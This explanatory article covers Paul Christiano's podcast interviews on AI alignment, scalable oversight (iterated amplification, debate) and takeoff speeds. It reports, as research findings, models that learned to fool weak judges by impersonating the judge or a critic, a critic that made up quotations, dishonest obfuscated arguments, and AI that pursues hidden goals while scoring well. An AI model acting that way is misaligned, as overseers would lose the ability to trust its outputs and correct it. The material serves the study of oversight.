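# Paul Christiano's 80,000 Hours interviews on AI alignment and takeoff

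## The two interviews and the problem they discuss

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its outputs. He works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what people want. He discussed that problem on The 80,000 Hours Podcast, at length in October 2018 (episode 44) and more briefly in August 2019 (episode 62). 80,000 Hours, which runs the podcast, is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The interviews cover how people could supervise AI smarter than they are, how quickly AI would change the world, and what would decide whether the change goes well.

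In 2018 Christiano had recently finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and was a researcher at OpenAI, which then had about 60 full-time staff. He told 80,000 Hours that his job was a mixture of writing code, running experiments and working out what people would need to know to build aligned AI five, ten or twenty years later. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a different podcast, dates the doctorate to 2017 and adds that he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center.

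Rob Wiblin, then Director of Research at 80,000 Hours, conducted both interviews. Episode 44 runs almost four hours because he recorded it in two sessions. His producer, Keiran Harris, called the first session his favourite episode so far, so Wiblin and Christiano recorded another 90 minutes on subjects they had missed. 80,000 Hours billed it as its longest interview to date.

The episode came out on 2 October 2018, and 80,000 Hours has released the same recording three more times. It rebroadcast the episode in 2020, then released it in April 2021 as *Dr Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* (2021), the fifth of ten episodes in a feed introducing newcomers to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. In September 2023 it included the episode in another set of ten, which 80,000 Hours (2023) described as "a crash course on transformative AI".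 The 2023 release contained no new interview, so the figures Christiano gave that year for timelines and risk come from other podcasts, including the Dwarkesh Podcast, and from his own writing. He reappeared on the 80,000 Hours feed in November 2026, but *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) is an edited recording of three public lectures, with an introduction by Wiblin.

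Episode 62, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), followed on 5 August 2019, and only part of it concerns AI. Its main question is what humanity could leave behind for a civilisation that evolves after human extinction. Christiano and Wiblin also discussed selling shares in harmful companies and whether creatine improves thinking or stuffy rooms impair it. They recorded a section on decision theory too, which Wiblin called "more or less a trainwreck" and released separately as an outtake. On AI, Christiano reported a year without big surprises. He still thought that badly aligned AI was one of the main ways to spoil the long-term future, though perhaps a slightly smaller part of the total problem than he had believed. The arguments below therefore come mostly from the 2018 interview.

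### Alignment and safety

Christiano calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, even if it makes mistakes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he used "safety" more broadly, to cover everything that might go badly with AI and the technical and political work that would improve the odds. Later in the interview, he gave examples of problems that alignment alone would not prevent. AI might become very good at designing explosives or biological weapons while remaining poor at helping governments agree to control them. Or people might align their own AI, only for that AI to build a successor and fail to align it.

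Christiano did not much like the word "safety". When machine-learning researchers heard the problem described as getting AI to do what we want, they tended to ask why anyone would call that safety, since it sounded like ordinary good engineering. He readily agreed that it was, but didn't think this was a reason to spend less on it.

The difficulty arises even though developers write the code and choose the training, because some goals are much easier to train for than others. Christiano's examples of easy goals were profit, visits to a website, and presses of a button by which users report that the AI did well. Developers can count all of these, but they have no such count for good policy or for progress in helping people figure out what they want. If machines come to make most decisions, and developers have trained them on whatever was easy to count, the world will get steadily better at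 producing profits and clicks without getting better at much else. His everyday example was YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which pushes people to spend more time on the site whether or not their lives improve.

The approval button is the most awkward of the examples because approval sounds like what an aligned system should earn. Christiano thought this was more or less right for a weak AI, which you want to do things that look good to you. But when a system is much more capable than its users, nobody fully understands what it is doing, and its actions may look good without being good.

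Small errors in a system's goals can also do a lot of damage when somebody looks for them. Christiano imagined an AI assistant with an almost correct idea of its owner's privacy. An attacker only has to create a situation where the assistant hands over information without recognising the leak. He told 80,000 Hours that he therefore expected most alignment problems to appear first as security problems.

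Christiano's interest in the subject began with a utilitarian concern for the very large populations that may live in the future. This led him to ask what could permanently change the course of civilisation. His two answers were extinction and a change in the values that steer the world. Such a change could be permanent because anything that pursues a goal competently can entrench itself and become hard to remove, as humans have. AI could bring it about if people hand control to systems with different goals.

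### The argument from competition

Wiblin asked how much of the lack of safety came from an arms race, in which developers rush because their rivals might get there first. Christiano replied that, in some sense, competitive pressure is "the only reason there's a problem".

Christiano argued that nobody knew how to build an AI that was both as effective as possible and robustly beneficial, so anyone deploying AI would have to give up some of one to get more of the other. A developer without rivals could accept a less effective system and wait for better methods, but a developer with rivals would fall behind by doing so. Competition therefore pushes everyone towards AI that is good at gaining influence or winning conflicts, whether or not it shares their values. Christiano saw two possible solutions. Developers could agree to hold back, or researchers could find ways to make AI aligned without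 making it less effective.

Christiano found the phrase "arms race" too narrow, because the pressure to develop AI quickly does not depend on war or even hostility. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could take some land and resources, opt out, and develop AI as slowly as they liked. But most resources are unclaimed, and faster technological progress brings a larger share of them. A country ten years ahead of another will reach space first and, over the very long run, claim more of what is there, even without a war.

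Christiano then softened the claim. He said that even without rivals, most people want nicer things next year, and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical to get richer. He guessed that the problem would then be "maybe" a third as large. Taken literally, this contradicts his remark that competition is the only reason for the problem, and he gave no calculation for the third. But the argument does not depend on the number. Even a single, very patient developer would face the technical difficulty. Competition matters because it leaves less time to deal with that difficulty, and impatience has the same effect on a smaller scale.

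Christiano thought agreements to hold back would be hard, though not hopeless. He was pessimistic about any serious agreement that rested on trust alone, and wanted monitoring and enforcement as well. But if firm A shows firm B all the code on its computing cluster, B still cannot tell whether that code is a cover for the real research unless it has watched A's staff produce it. By then B has learned enough to copy A's work. The firms could each place monitors they trust inside the other, and try to check the work without revealing enough to copy it. Or they could give up on secrecy, develop AI more or less jointly, and compensate the leader for its lost advantage. Christiano thought such sharing would be hard to arrange if the United States and China each believed it was ahead, and easy if each believed it was behind.

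### What decides the outcome

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the largest source of variance in how things turn out is how hard the alignment problem is. The second is how people behave, meaning how much they invest, whether they can reach agreements, and how far out of their way they would go to avoid a catastrophe. The third is technical research done in advance. Ranking human behaviour second fits his argument about competition well enough, because if alignment turns out to be easy, developers give up almost nothing by building an aligned system, and rivalry gives them little reason to cut corners.

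This ranking reflects how much each factor could change the result, which is little guide to where an extra person or dollar would help most. No one can make the problem itself easier. Christiano says that changing how people behave by 10% would be an "epic project", whereas 10% more technical research would be "incredibly cheap". Technical research may therefore be the best factor to work on, even though it ranks third.

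That case depends on the problem being neither trivial nor hopeless, and in 2018 Christiano thought it was too early to say whether it was. He gave some weight, but not much, to the intuition that it should be easy. The intuition is that people build the AI, choose how to train it and can inspect its computations, and that helpful behaviour is far from reasoning about how to crush humanity. He thought the answer depended on how developers actually produce AI systems, and those details made him less optimistic.

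A sceptic can also argue that if alignment is easy, the field will solve it anyway, and if it is extremely hard, early research won't help and people should put their effort into policy. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the difficulty lies somewhere in between, where early work makes a difference. He also replied that if the problem does call for drastic policy, people need to know that as soon as possible, and they will only find out by working on it. This second reply is stronger because it holds even for someone who doubts that the middle range is likely.

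### Prosaic AI

Researchers need a specific kind of AI to study in order to learn how hard alignment is. Christiano chose what he called prosaic AI, which is powerful AI built by scaling up known machine-learning methods, with no new insight into the nature of intelligence. In the version he described to 80,000 Hours, developers pick a very broad class of models and an objective that scores behaviour. They then search the class for a model that scores well, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in many small steps, each meant to improve the score. An alignment researcher can treat all this as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs and improves according to its scores. New designs inside the box do not matter much unless they change that basic arrangement.

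Christiano had three reasons for starting with prosaic AI. First, it is concrete, so people can work on it now instead of guessing at future inventions. Second, even if powerful AI needs further ideas, it will probably still use gradient descent over large models, so developers will need to know how to do that safely. Third, existing methods might go further than most people expect. In that case powerful AI would arrive partly by surprise, leaving little time for new safety work, and earlier preparation would matter most.

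None of these reasons requires confidence that scaling will work, but Christiano thought it would with enough computing power. Evolution produced human intelligence by varying organisms and keeping those that reproduced best, which he saw as essentially the same kind of search as machine learning. On a naive comparison, experiments about 20 orders of magnitude larger than those of 2018 would certainly be enough, but he was unsure how much less would also work. One objection is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky, and that we see its success only because we are the result. Christiano drew his answer from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Octopuses are also fairly intelligent, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm, so any extraordinary luck must have come very early. This doesn't show how much computing power is needed, but it makes it harder to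 argue that the methods of 2018 would get stuck near where they were.

Two groups rejected the project. The first thought existing methods would never go far enough to matter. The second, notably people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought they might, but that nobody would be able to align the result. Christiano replied to the first group that the loss would be modest if they were right. He thought someone surveying AI methods in 1990 would have given more than a tenth of their attention to the kind that succeeded, though he was unsure how much more. Even alignment work on the expert systems of earlier decades, which reasoned from large sets of hand-written rules, would have given the field practice and raised many of the same philosophical questions. He would have been happy with a field that studied one technique for 15 years and then moved on to the next.

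### Corrigibility

Prosaic AI leaves open what developers should train a system to want. One approach is to write down what humans ultimately value and get the AI to pursue it. Christiano thought many effective altruists had picked up a crude version of this idea, in which someone hands an AI an explicit goal and the outcome depends entirely on choosing the right one. He preferred to aim for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help people understand it, correct it and keep control of it. A corrigible AI doesn't need a complete theory of what is good, as long as it takes part in a process that lets people notice and fix mistakes.

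In the 2019 episode, as Wiblin and Harris record, Christiano said that six years earlier he had believed an AI would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had since adopted the more commonsense view that if a system respects people's short-term preferences well enough, they can still change course later. This standard is much easier to meet. A small error in a final statement of human values could last forever, but people can repair a small error in a corrigible system as long as the error doesn't stop the system from accepting repairs.

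In 2018 he had made a similar point to 80,000 Hours with a comparison to breeding. Trying to evolve a creature that cares about precisely the right notion of human flourishing, and then letting it loose on the universe, "doesn't sound great". He found it easier to imagine evolving one that is really helpful and doesn't kill everyone, even across a wide range of environments. He admitted that corrigibility is more complicated than it first appears. One objection is that people think slowly and would soon know too little about advanced systems to correct them usefully. Christiano answered that each generation of AI would do most of the work of correcting the next on people's behalf. This is the idea behind iterated amplification, his proposal for training an AI under a human who has copies of that AI as assistants.

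## Using AI to supervise AI: iterated amplification and debate

Christiano's starting point was that an aligned AI is easier to train if the overseer, the person or team that judges the AI's behaviour during training, is smarter than the AI. He told 80,000 Hours that many alignment techniques implicitly assume that a human can understand what the AI is doing, or at least tell good decisions from bad ones, and that these techniques will struggle once no human can. He therefore split the problem into training an aligned AI given a smarter overseer and producing an overseer that stays smarter as the AI improves.

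### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a way to produce that overseer. Training begins with a weak AI, which a human can judge alone. Once the AI is useful, the human uses several copies of it as assistants. Together they should make better judgements than any one copy could, so they can train a slightly better AI. Copies of the better AI then become the assistants, and the cycle repeats. By the end the human does very little, and the overseer is mostly a team of copies of the AI in training.

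Christiano imagined an AI that thinks for two seconds before each decision, and compared its overseers to 20 people who are each very slightly less smart than the person they oversee. Twenty copies of the AI, each thinking for two seconds, do 40 seconds of work. If the next model learned to fit all of that work into a single two-second answer, 20 copies of it would do the equivalent of 800 seconds of work. After a third round, one two-second answer would contain the equivalent of 16,000 seconds of work, or almost four and a half hours. These figures are an upper limit. A team always loses something when it divides up a task, and Christiano assumed much smaller gains, with each new AI only about one gradient step ahead of its overseers.

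The team has two jobs. The first is to score the AI's behaviour, because the AI learns from those scores. Christiano hoped that the team could break a question like "how good was this action?" into easier questions and share them out. The second is to check that the AI won't fail badly in situations that never came up in training. The team could use adversarial training, which means inventing situations in which the AI might misbehave, ideally ones the AI can't tell from real ones, and training it on those as well. Or the team could look inside the AI and penalise bad ways of thinking directly. Christiano said that researchers understood this second job less well than the first.

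*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives reasons to think that a team of copies of a model could outperform one copy. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system could ask one copy about construction costs and another about which passengers would benefit, then weigh up the answers. The collaboration doesn't need to be efficient, because the next model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike a company's staff, they have no careers or rivalries to manage. That last advantage assumes the copies are trying to do the job, which is part of what the method has to establish.

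Their experiments covered five toy problems with known answers. In one, the AI was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after dozens of shuffles. Twenty shuffles are the same as 10 shuffles followed by 10 more, so an AI that can handle short sequences can help find the answers for longer ones. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split up a problem, whereas the directly trained AI needed tens of millions of solved problems.

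But a hand-written program split up the tasks, and no human took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The experiments did show that training can remain stable when an AI learns from a team of its own copies, which was not obvious beforehand.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit on whose board Christiano sat, studied whether people can split up hard tasks. It first had people divide the tasks themselves, but by late 2019 it had switched to dividing up the checking of an expert's work. In an experiment it reported in January 2020 (Ought 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a true or false claim about it. The expert backed the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step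 of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method got 69% right under the best-performing rule for combining judgements, which Ought chose after seeing the results. Other rules gave between 55% and 67%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

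Dividing a task can fail when nobody sees the whole. In one case, an expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the review calling them "kids" and "brats". The full review made it clear that they were older (one was a college graduate), but the second expert could find no short quotation that proved it. Other tasks are easier to divide. In *solving math problems by relay*, an experiment in which people worked in ten-minute turns, a participant could write a fast test for prime numbers without understanding the rest of the problem. The experiments don't establish how many important tasks can be divided this way.

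### Debate

Christiano's example for debate was an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics its human overseer can't follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject proposals like it and give up on good ideas that people don't understand. Debate adds a second AI to attack the proposal. The two AIs argue back and forth until the dispute reaches a point the overseer can judge, and training rewards whichever AI wins.

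Debate might let a judge assess harder questions than they could directly, because the critic can choose any line of attack. If there are 10 possible replies at each turn and the debate lasts six turns, there are a million possible lines of argument. The judge follows only one, but if the critic picked the most damaging line and still lost, the others would presumably have failed too.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made this precise for an idealised judge. Let H be a judge who can do only quick calculations, q the question, x Alice's statement and y Bob's reply. Alice wins a two-turn debate if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning she can make a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). A quick judge who sees only an answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in the class NP,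 whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many there are below a million, and the judge has no time to count. Alice must also say how many fall in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Bob has to know which half is wrong every time.

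Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

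The comparison slightly favors debate, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and the judge again chose among all ten, the results were 74.4% and 59.7%. Debate still helped, but much of the gain came from making the liar commit in advance. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, whereas someone arguing in words can lie about almost anything.

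Christiano's main doubt was whether debate favours the truth, even before a judge with no human biases. He asked 80,000 Hours to picture a smart, experienced judge who knows no calculus, listening to two quantum physicists argue about an accelerator experiment. The judge could not learn the physics during the debate. Christiano could imagine this working, but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect", and he thought society had a poor record of settling disputes across such large gaps in expertise.

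Christiano hoped that above some threshold of judging ability, longer debates lead to more accurate conclusions. He didn't know whether such a threshold existed or whether humans were above it. Below it, both AIs would learn to argue for whatever sounds best, since each chooses what to argue for. That would be worse than one honest AI losing to one liar. Training would also teach the AIs to exploit any consistent bias in the judge. Random mistakes would matter much less because they average out over many debates.

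Christiano thought it very likely that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail, because both rely on AI to break a judgement into pieces a human can handle. Wiblin and Harris record that by 2019 he was on a small team at OpenAI working on both, and that people who had started from one idea were running experiments that resembled the other.

### The disagreement with MIRI

Christiano described to 80,000 Hours two of MIRI's objections to his work on prosaic AI, one for each of the team's jobs.

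The first is that an AI can earn perfect scores in training while having a different goal. Evolution selected humans for having many offspring, but humans ended up with a mixture of other desires, which in modern conditions no longer lead them to have as many children as they could. An AI selected for helping people might likewise help only as a by-product of other goals, and stop when its circumstances change. Christiano replied that nothing in evolution was designed to prevent this. Humans evolved in whatever environments happened to exist, while AI developers can design the training environments. In the analogy, an adversary who noticed that humans love art would build environments full of chances to make art, and select against anyone who made it instead of having children.

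This reply shows that the problem may be solvable, but not how to solve it. The adversary has to think of the dangerous situation before the AI meets it, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Christiano saw no fundamental reason for it to be impossible, but admitted that it "currently looks really hard".

MIRI's other objection is that amplification moves the difficulty without reducing it. If someone can combine 20 AIs into a team that is smarter than its members and still aligned, they have already solved alignment, and the rest of the method adds little. Christiano had no direct rebuttal. He took the objection mainly as an argument for studying that step first and agreed that it was a central uncertainty. MIRI's research might help resolve it, though he guessed that the same people would make several times more progress by working on the question directly.

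Christiano thought that if aligning prosaic AI turned out to be impossible, people would need a clear explanation of why to persuade the rest of the field to change course. Asked how the disagreement would look in 50 years, he gave 50–60% to his view having been clearly right and 10–20% to its having been clearly wrong. He also said he was glad MIRI was doing its work.

### Obfuscated arguments

Some of the best evidence against the 2018 hopes came from Christiano. *Debate update*, which he wrote with Barnes in 2020, reports on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To keep debaters from exploiting ambiguous words, for example, they let an opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, who didn't know how the argument had gone since. But none of the changes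 stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument with an error that neither side could find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but nobody had found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factors below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one part is false but not which, because knowing would be a step towards factoring the number. Bob could always point to the wrong half in the game of counting primes, but here he doesn't know which of the million lines of argument to follow, so they don't help him.

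Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, but for all their physics questions they could build dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the answer. A dishonest debater can also counter a long, correct argument by saying that it must contain an error somewhere.

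Writing out every step for the judge does not solve this problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when broken into steps that a human can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work only for arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, and that amplification probably faces the same limit.

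*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Suppose one part in 100 is false and nobody, including the prover, can tell which. The estimator can give every part 99%, and the prover must then pick a part and show that its probability is wrong, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the error is. The guarantee is a theorem about idealised debaters. It covers only arguments whose conclusions don't flip when those probabilities change slightly, and it doesn't show how many real arguments meet that condition.

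### Experiments up to 2026

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and finds that debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters made the judge more accurate on questions about stories, which were also hidden from the judge. Debate faces a harder test when the judge can already see everything relevant, because it then has to improve the judge's reasoning.

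Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people across five experiments, using unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half began with a mistaken view of their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Talking to a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from 85% to 79%.

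Some of this unevenness may depend on how the judge compares with the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which debate's power comes from its length, although Elasky and colleagues did not train their models to debate.

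In 2018, Christiano told listeners who wanted a convincing demonstration of debate to come back in six months, but it took closer to eight years. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key. When the model trained without an opponent, it soon learned to fool the judge, and its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

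Adding a critic that earned rewards for discrediting the solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge, an extra round in which the model answered its critic also helped. This suggests longer debates may be worth having after all when the judge is weaker.

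The same experiment gives some support to Christiano's doubt about truth. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to fooling the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. Telling the critic to be honest did not change what it eventually learned, because the rewards outweighed the instructions. Facing the weakened judge, it made up quotations. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, even though it could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

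MIRI's first objection remains largely untested. Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers and found that training overrode the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test. A model following an instruction is different from one that has developed its own goal, and they measured accuracy on the same kind of problem the model was trained on.

Google DeepMind has trained a model through debate, but only as research. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory uses debate or iterated amplification to train the models it releases. When a task has no answer key, developers commonly have one AI rate another's answers. This applies Christiano's idea of using AI to supervise AI, but without an opposing AI to challenge the answers.

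## Gradual takeoff and the timeline forecasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large economic effects to doing nearly everything people do. Its length partly determines how much time developers have to test methods like debate on powerful systems. Many people who worried about alignment expected takeoff to last days, weeks or months. Christiano had argued for some time that it would be slower, but he told 80,000 Hours that his "slow" was still very fast by most people's standards. He thought about two years was plausible.

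He also agreed with the others that progress would be explosive once AI reached human level, but they disagreed about what the world would be like just before then. Christiano expected human-level AI to arrive in a much stranger world, already full of systems almost as good, so owning the best one would give a smaller advantage. In the world of 2018, a human-level AI would have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

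His essay *Takeoff speeds*, from earlier in 2018, turned this into the claim that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss this claim at length. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, when 3–4% is normal, so even the slow version begins with faster growth than any in modern history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

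Growth has usually followed this pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for times when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. It finds two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse. A fast takeoff would be very unusual by this measure, but not unprecedented.

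### The case for gradual progress

Christiano's main argument is that people nearly always build a bad version of something before they build a great one. There were bad computers before fast ones, and expensive, unreliable explosives before big ones. If a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect, the world will change a lot before human-level AI exists. The argument depends most on this assumption about the worse version's effect, which is also what his critics mostly attacked.

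Christiano thought the pattern was most reliable for things people are trying hard to improve. The number of books in the world once jumped, but nobody was trying to maximise it. The speed at which people can send information has changed more steadily, because people care about it. He expected the usefulness of AI to increase in the same way. He accepted nuclear weapons as the strongest exception, but said there had been much better reasons to expect a jump there than anyone had offered for AI.

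Human intelligence looks like another exception. Apes and humans have fairly similar brains, but only humans have built a civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution was selecting for success at the things primates do, not for civilisation, and that the ability to accumulate culture came along incidentally. He thought that if evolution had been selecting for civilisation, less intelligent animals would have built worse ones earlier. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if AI makes a similar jump, it should do so while it is still much less intelligent than people and too weak to dominate anyone.

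Christiano used chess to explain why weak AI could matter a lot. A program can beat any human at chess with far less computation than an insect's brain uses, because evolution didn't design people to play chess. Evolution didn't design people to do science either, so Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI with the brainpower of a crow, if built for science and engineering, would do both much better than humans.

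### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. He granted that there is always some earlier, worse version, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which a tiny change separates a chain reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing.

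Yudkowsky argued that we can learn from the jump in human evolution whatever evolution was selecting for. A modest number of genetic changes separates humans from chimpanzees, yet a brain selected for tasks like chipping hand axes turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. So designs that general exist, and AI developers might find one too. Christiano's explanation shows that AI could develop differently, but gives little reason to be confident that it will.

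Yudkowsky also doubted that weak AI would measurably speed up economic growth. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He expected regulation to hold back AI in the same way, and growth to stay near its usual rate until AI killed everyone. This is partly an objection to Christiano's choice of measure, since AI could improve smoothly for years, and change research and warfare, without world output doubling in four years.

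Christiano answered by looking at the speed of AI research itself. At some point, he argued, AI will make the whole field twice as productive. He imagined the next doubling taking perhaps six months, and the one after that three. AI should overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, not when it is thousands of times faster. And if some system could go from modest to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have become overwhelmingly powerful first.

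Christiano named two ways takeoff could fail to be gradual. People might refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly change their minds, or spending might jump from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, as a smaller case of the second, because a large laboratory had entered a field led by individual programmers. He thought a surprise like that could not happen in an industry that had already spent trillions.

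Yudkowsky thought somebody still could, because inventors often succeed where few others are investing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, accounted for very little of the world's spending on transport. So the two men disagreed about whether powerful AI would come from the part of the industry where everyone was already spending. So far it has, since the strongest systems come from a few of the best-funded companies. But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that this could happen and wouldn't change the outcome.

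### The mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, since Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were about the period just before the world ends. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

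Yudkowsky won the bet. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that in July 2025 both companies announced models that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose techniques. Both models solved the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the mix of problems was unlucky for measuring progress, because the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder.

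The result counts against Christiano, but not heavily, since neither man had thought a gold likely. He had written beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He expected to raise them somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He had also warned that the contest was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in fields that many people are working on, because few people had invested in getting AI to prove theorems.

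### How fast is gradual?

Christiano thought people misjudge AI by comparing it with the narrow range of human ability. He preferred to compare it with a series of animals, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans. Each step up takes roughly ten times as much computation. In 2018 he guessed that AI was roughly at the level of insects.

Christiano suggested that the cost of AI might halve every six to 12 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about 3.3 halvings, or 20 to 40 months, so a two-year takeoff would cover about one tenfold gain.

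That seems too slow to fit another of his illustrations, in which AI takes over science from humans a year after it reaches the level of a crow. Crows are two steps below humans, and two steps should take 40 to 80 months. But Christiano guessed that progress would become explosive before AI reached the human level, at least one step below it and possibly two or three. Developers can also spend more each year, which the calculation leaves out.

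If capability instead doubles every three months, a step takes only ten months. Christiano called this the best argument for a fast takeoff. Nothing special has to happen at human level for AI to go from barely useful to militarily decisive in less than a year, and a developer could keep it secret for that long. So his arguments against sudden jumps don't rule out a fast takeoff, because capability can grow smoothly and still very fast.

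Tom Davidson later modelled the question in more detail for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He guessed that training AI to do all tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. His model's median time for that 10,000-fold increase was three years, with investment growing and AI doing more of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

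Davidson's takeoff involves four tenfold increases in three years, or one every nine months, which is close to the pace that worried Christiano. It still lasts for years because it requires four of them. The comparison is rough because training compute and brain size are different measures, but it suggests that the number of increases matters as much as their speed.

By 2023 Christiano sounded less gradualist. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel, he still doubted that usefulness jumped suddenly between chimpanzees and humans. He thought a chimpanzee bred to be a good employee would be worth quite a lot. But he suspected that the gap between the two species was smaller than that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so AI might cross it in less than one generation of models. He now expected the change to be "pretty abrupt".

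### What a gradual takeoff changes

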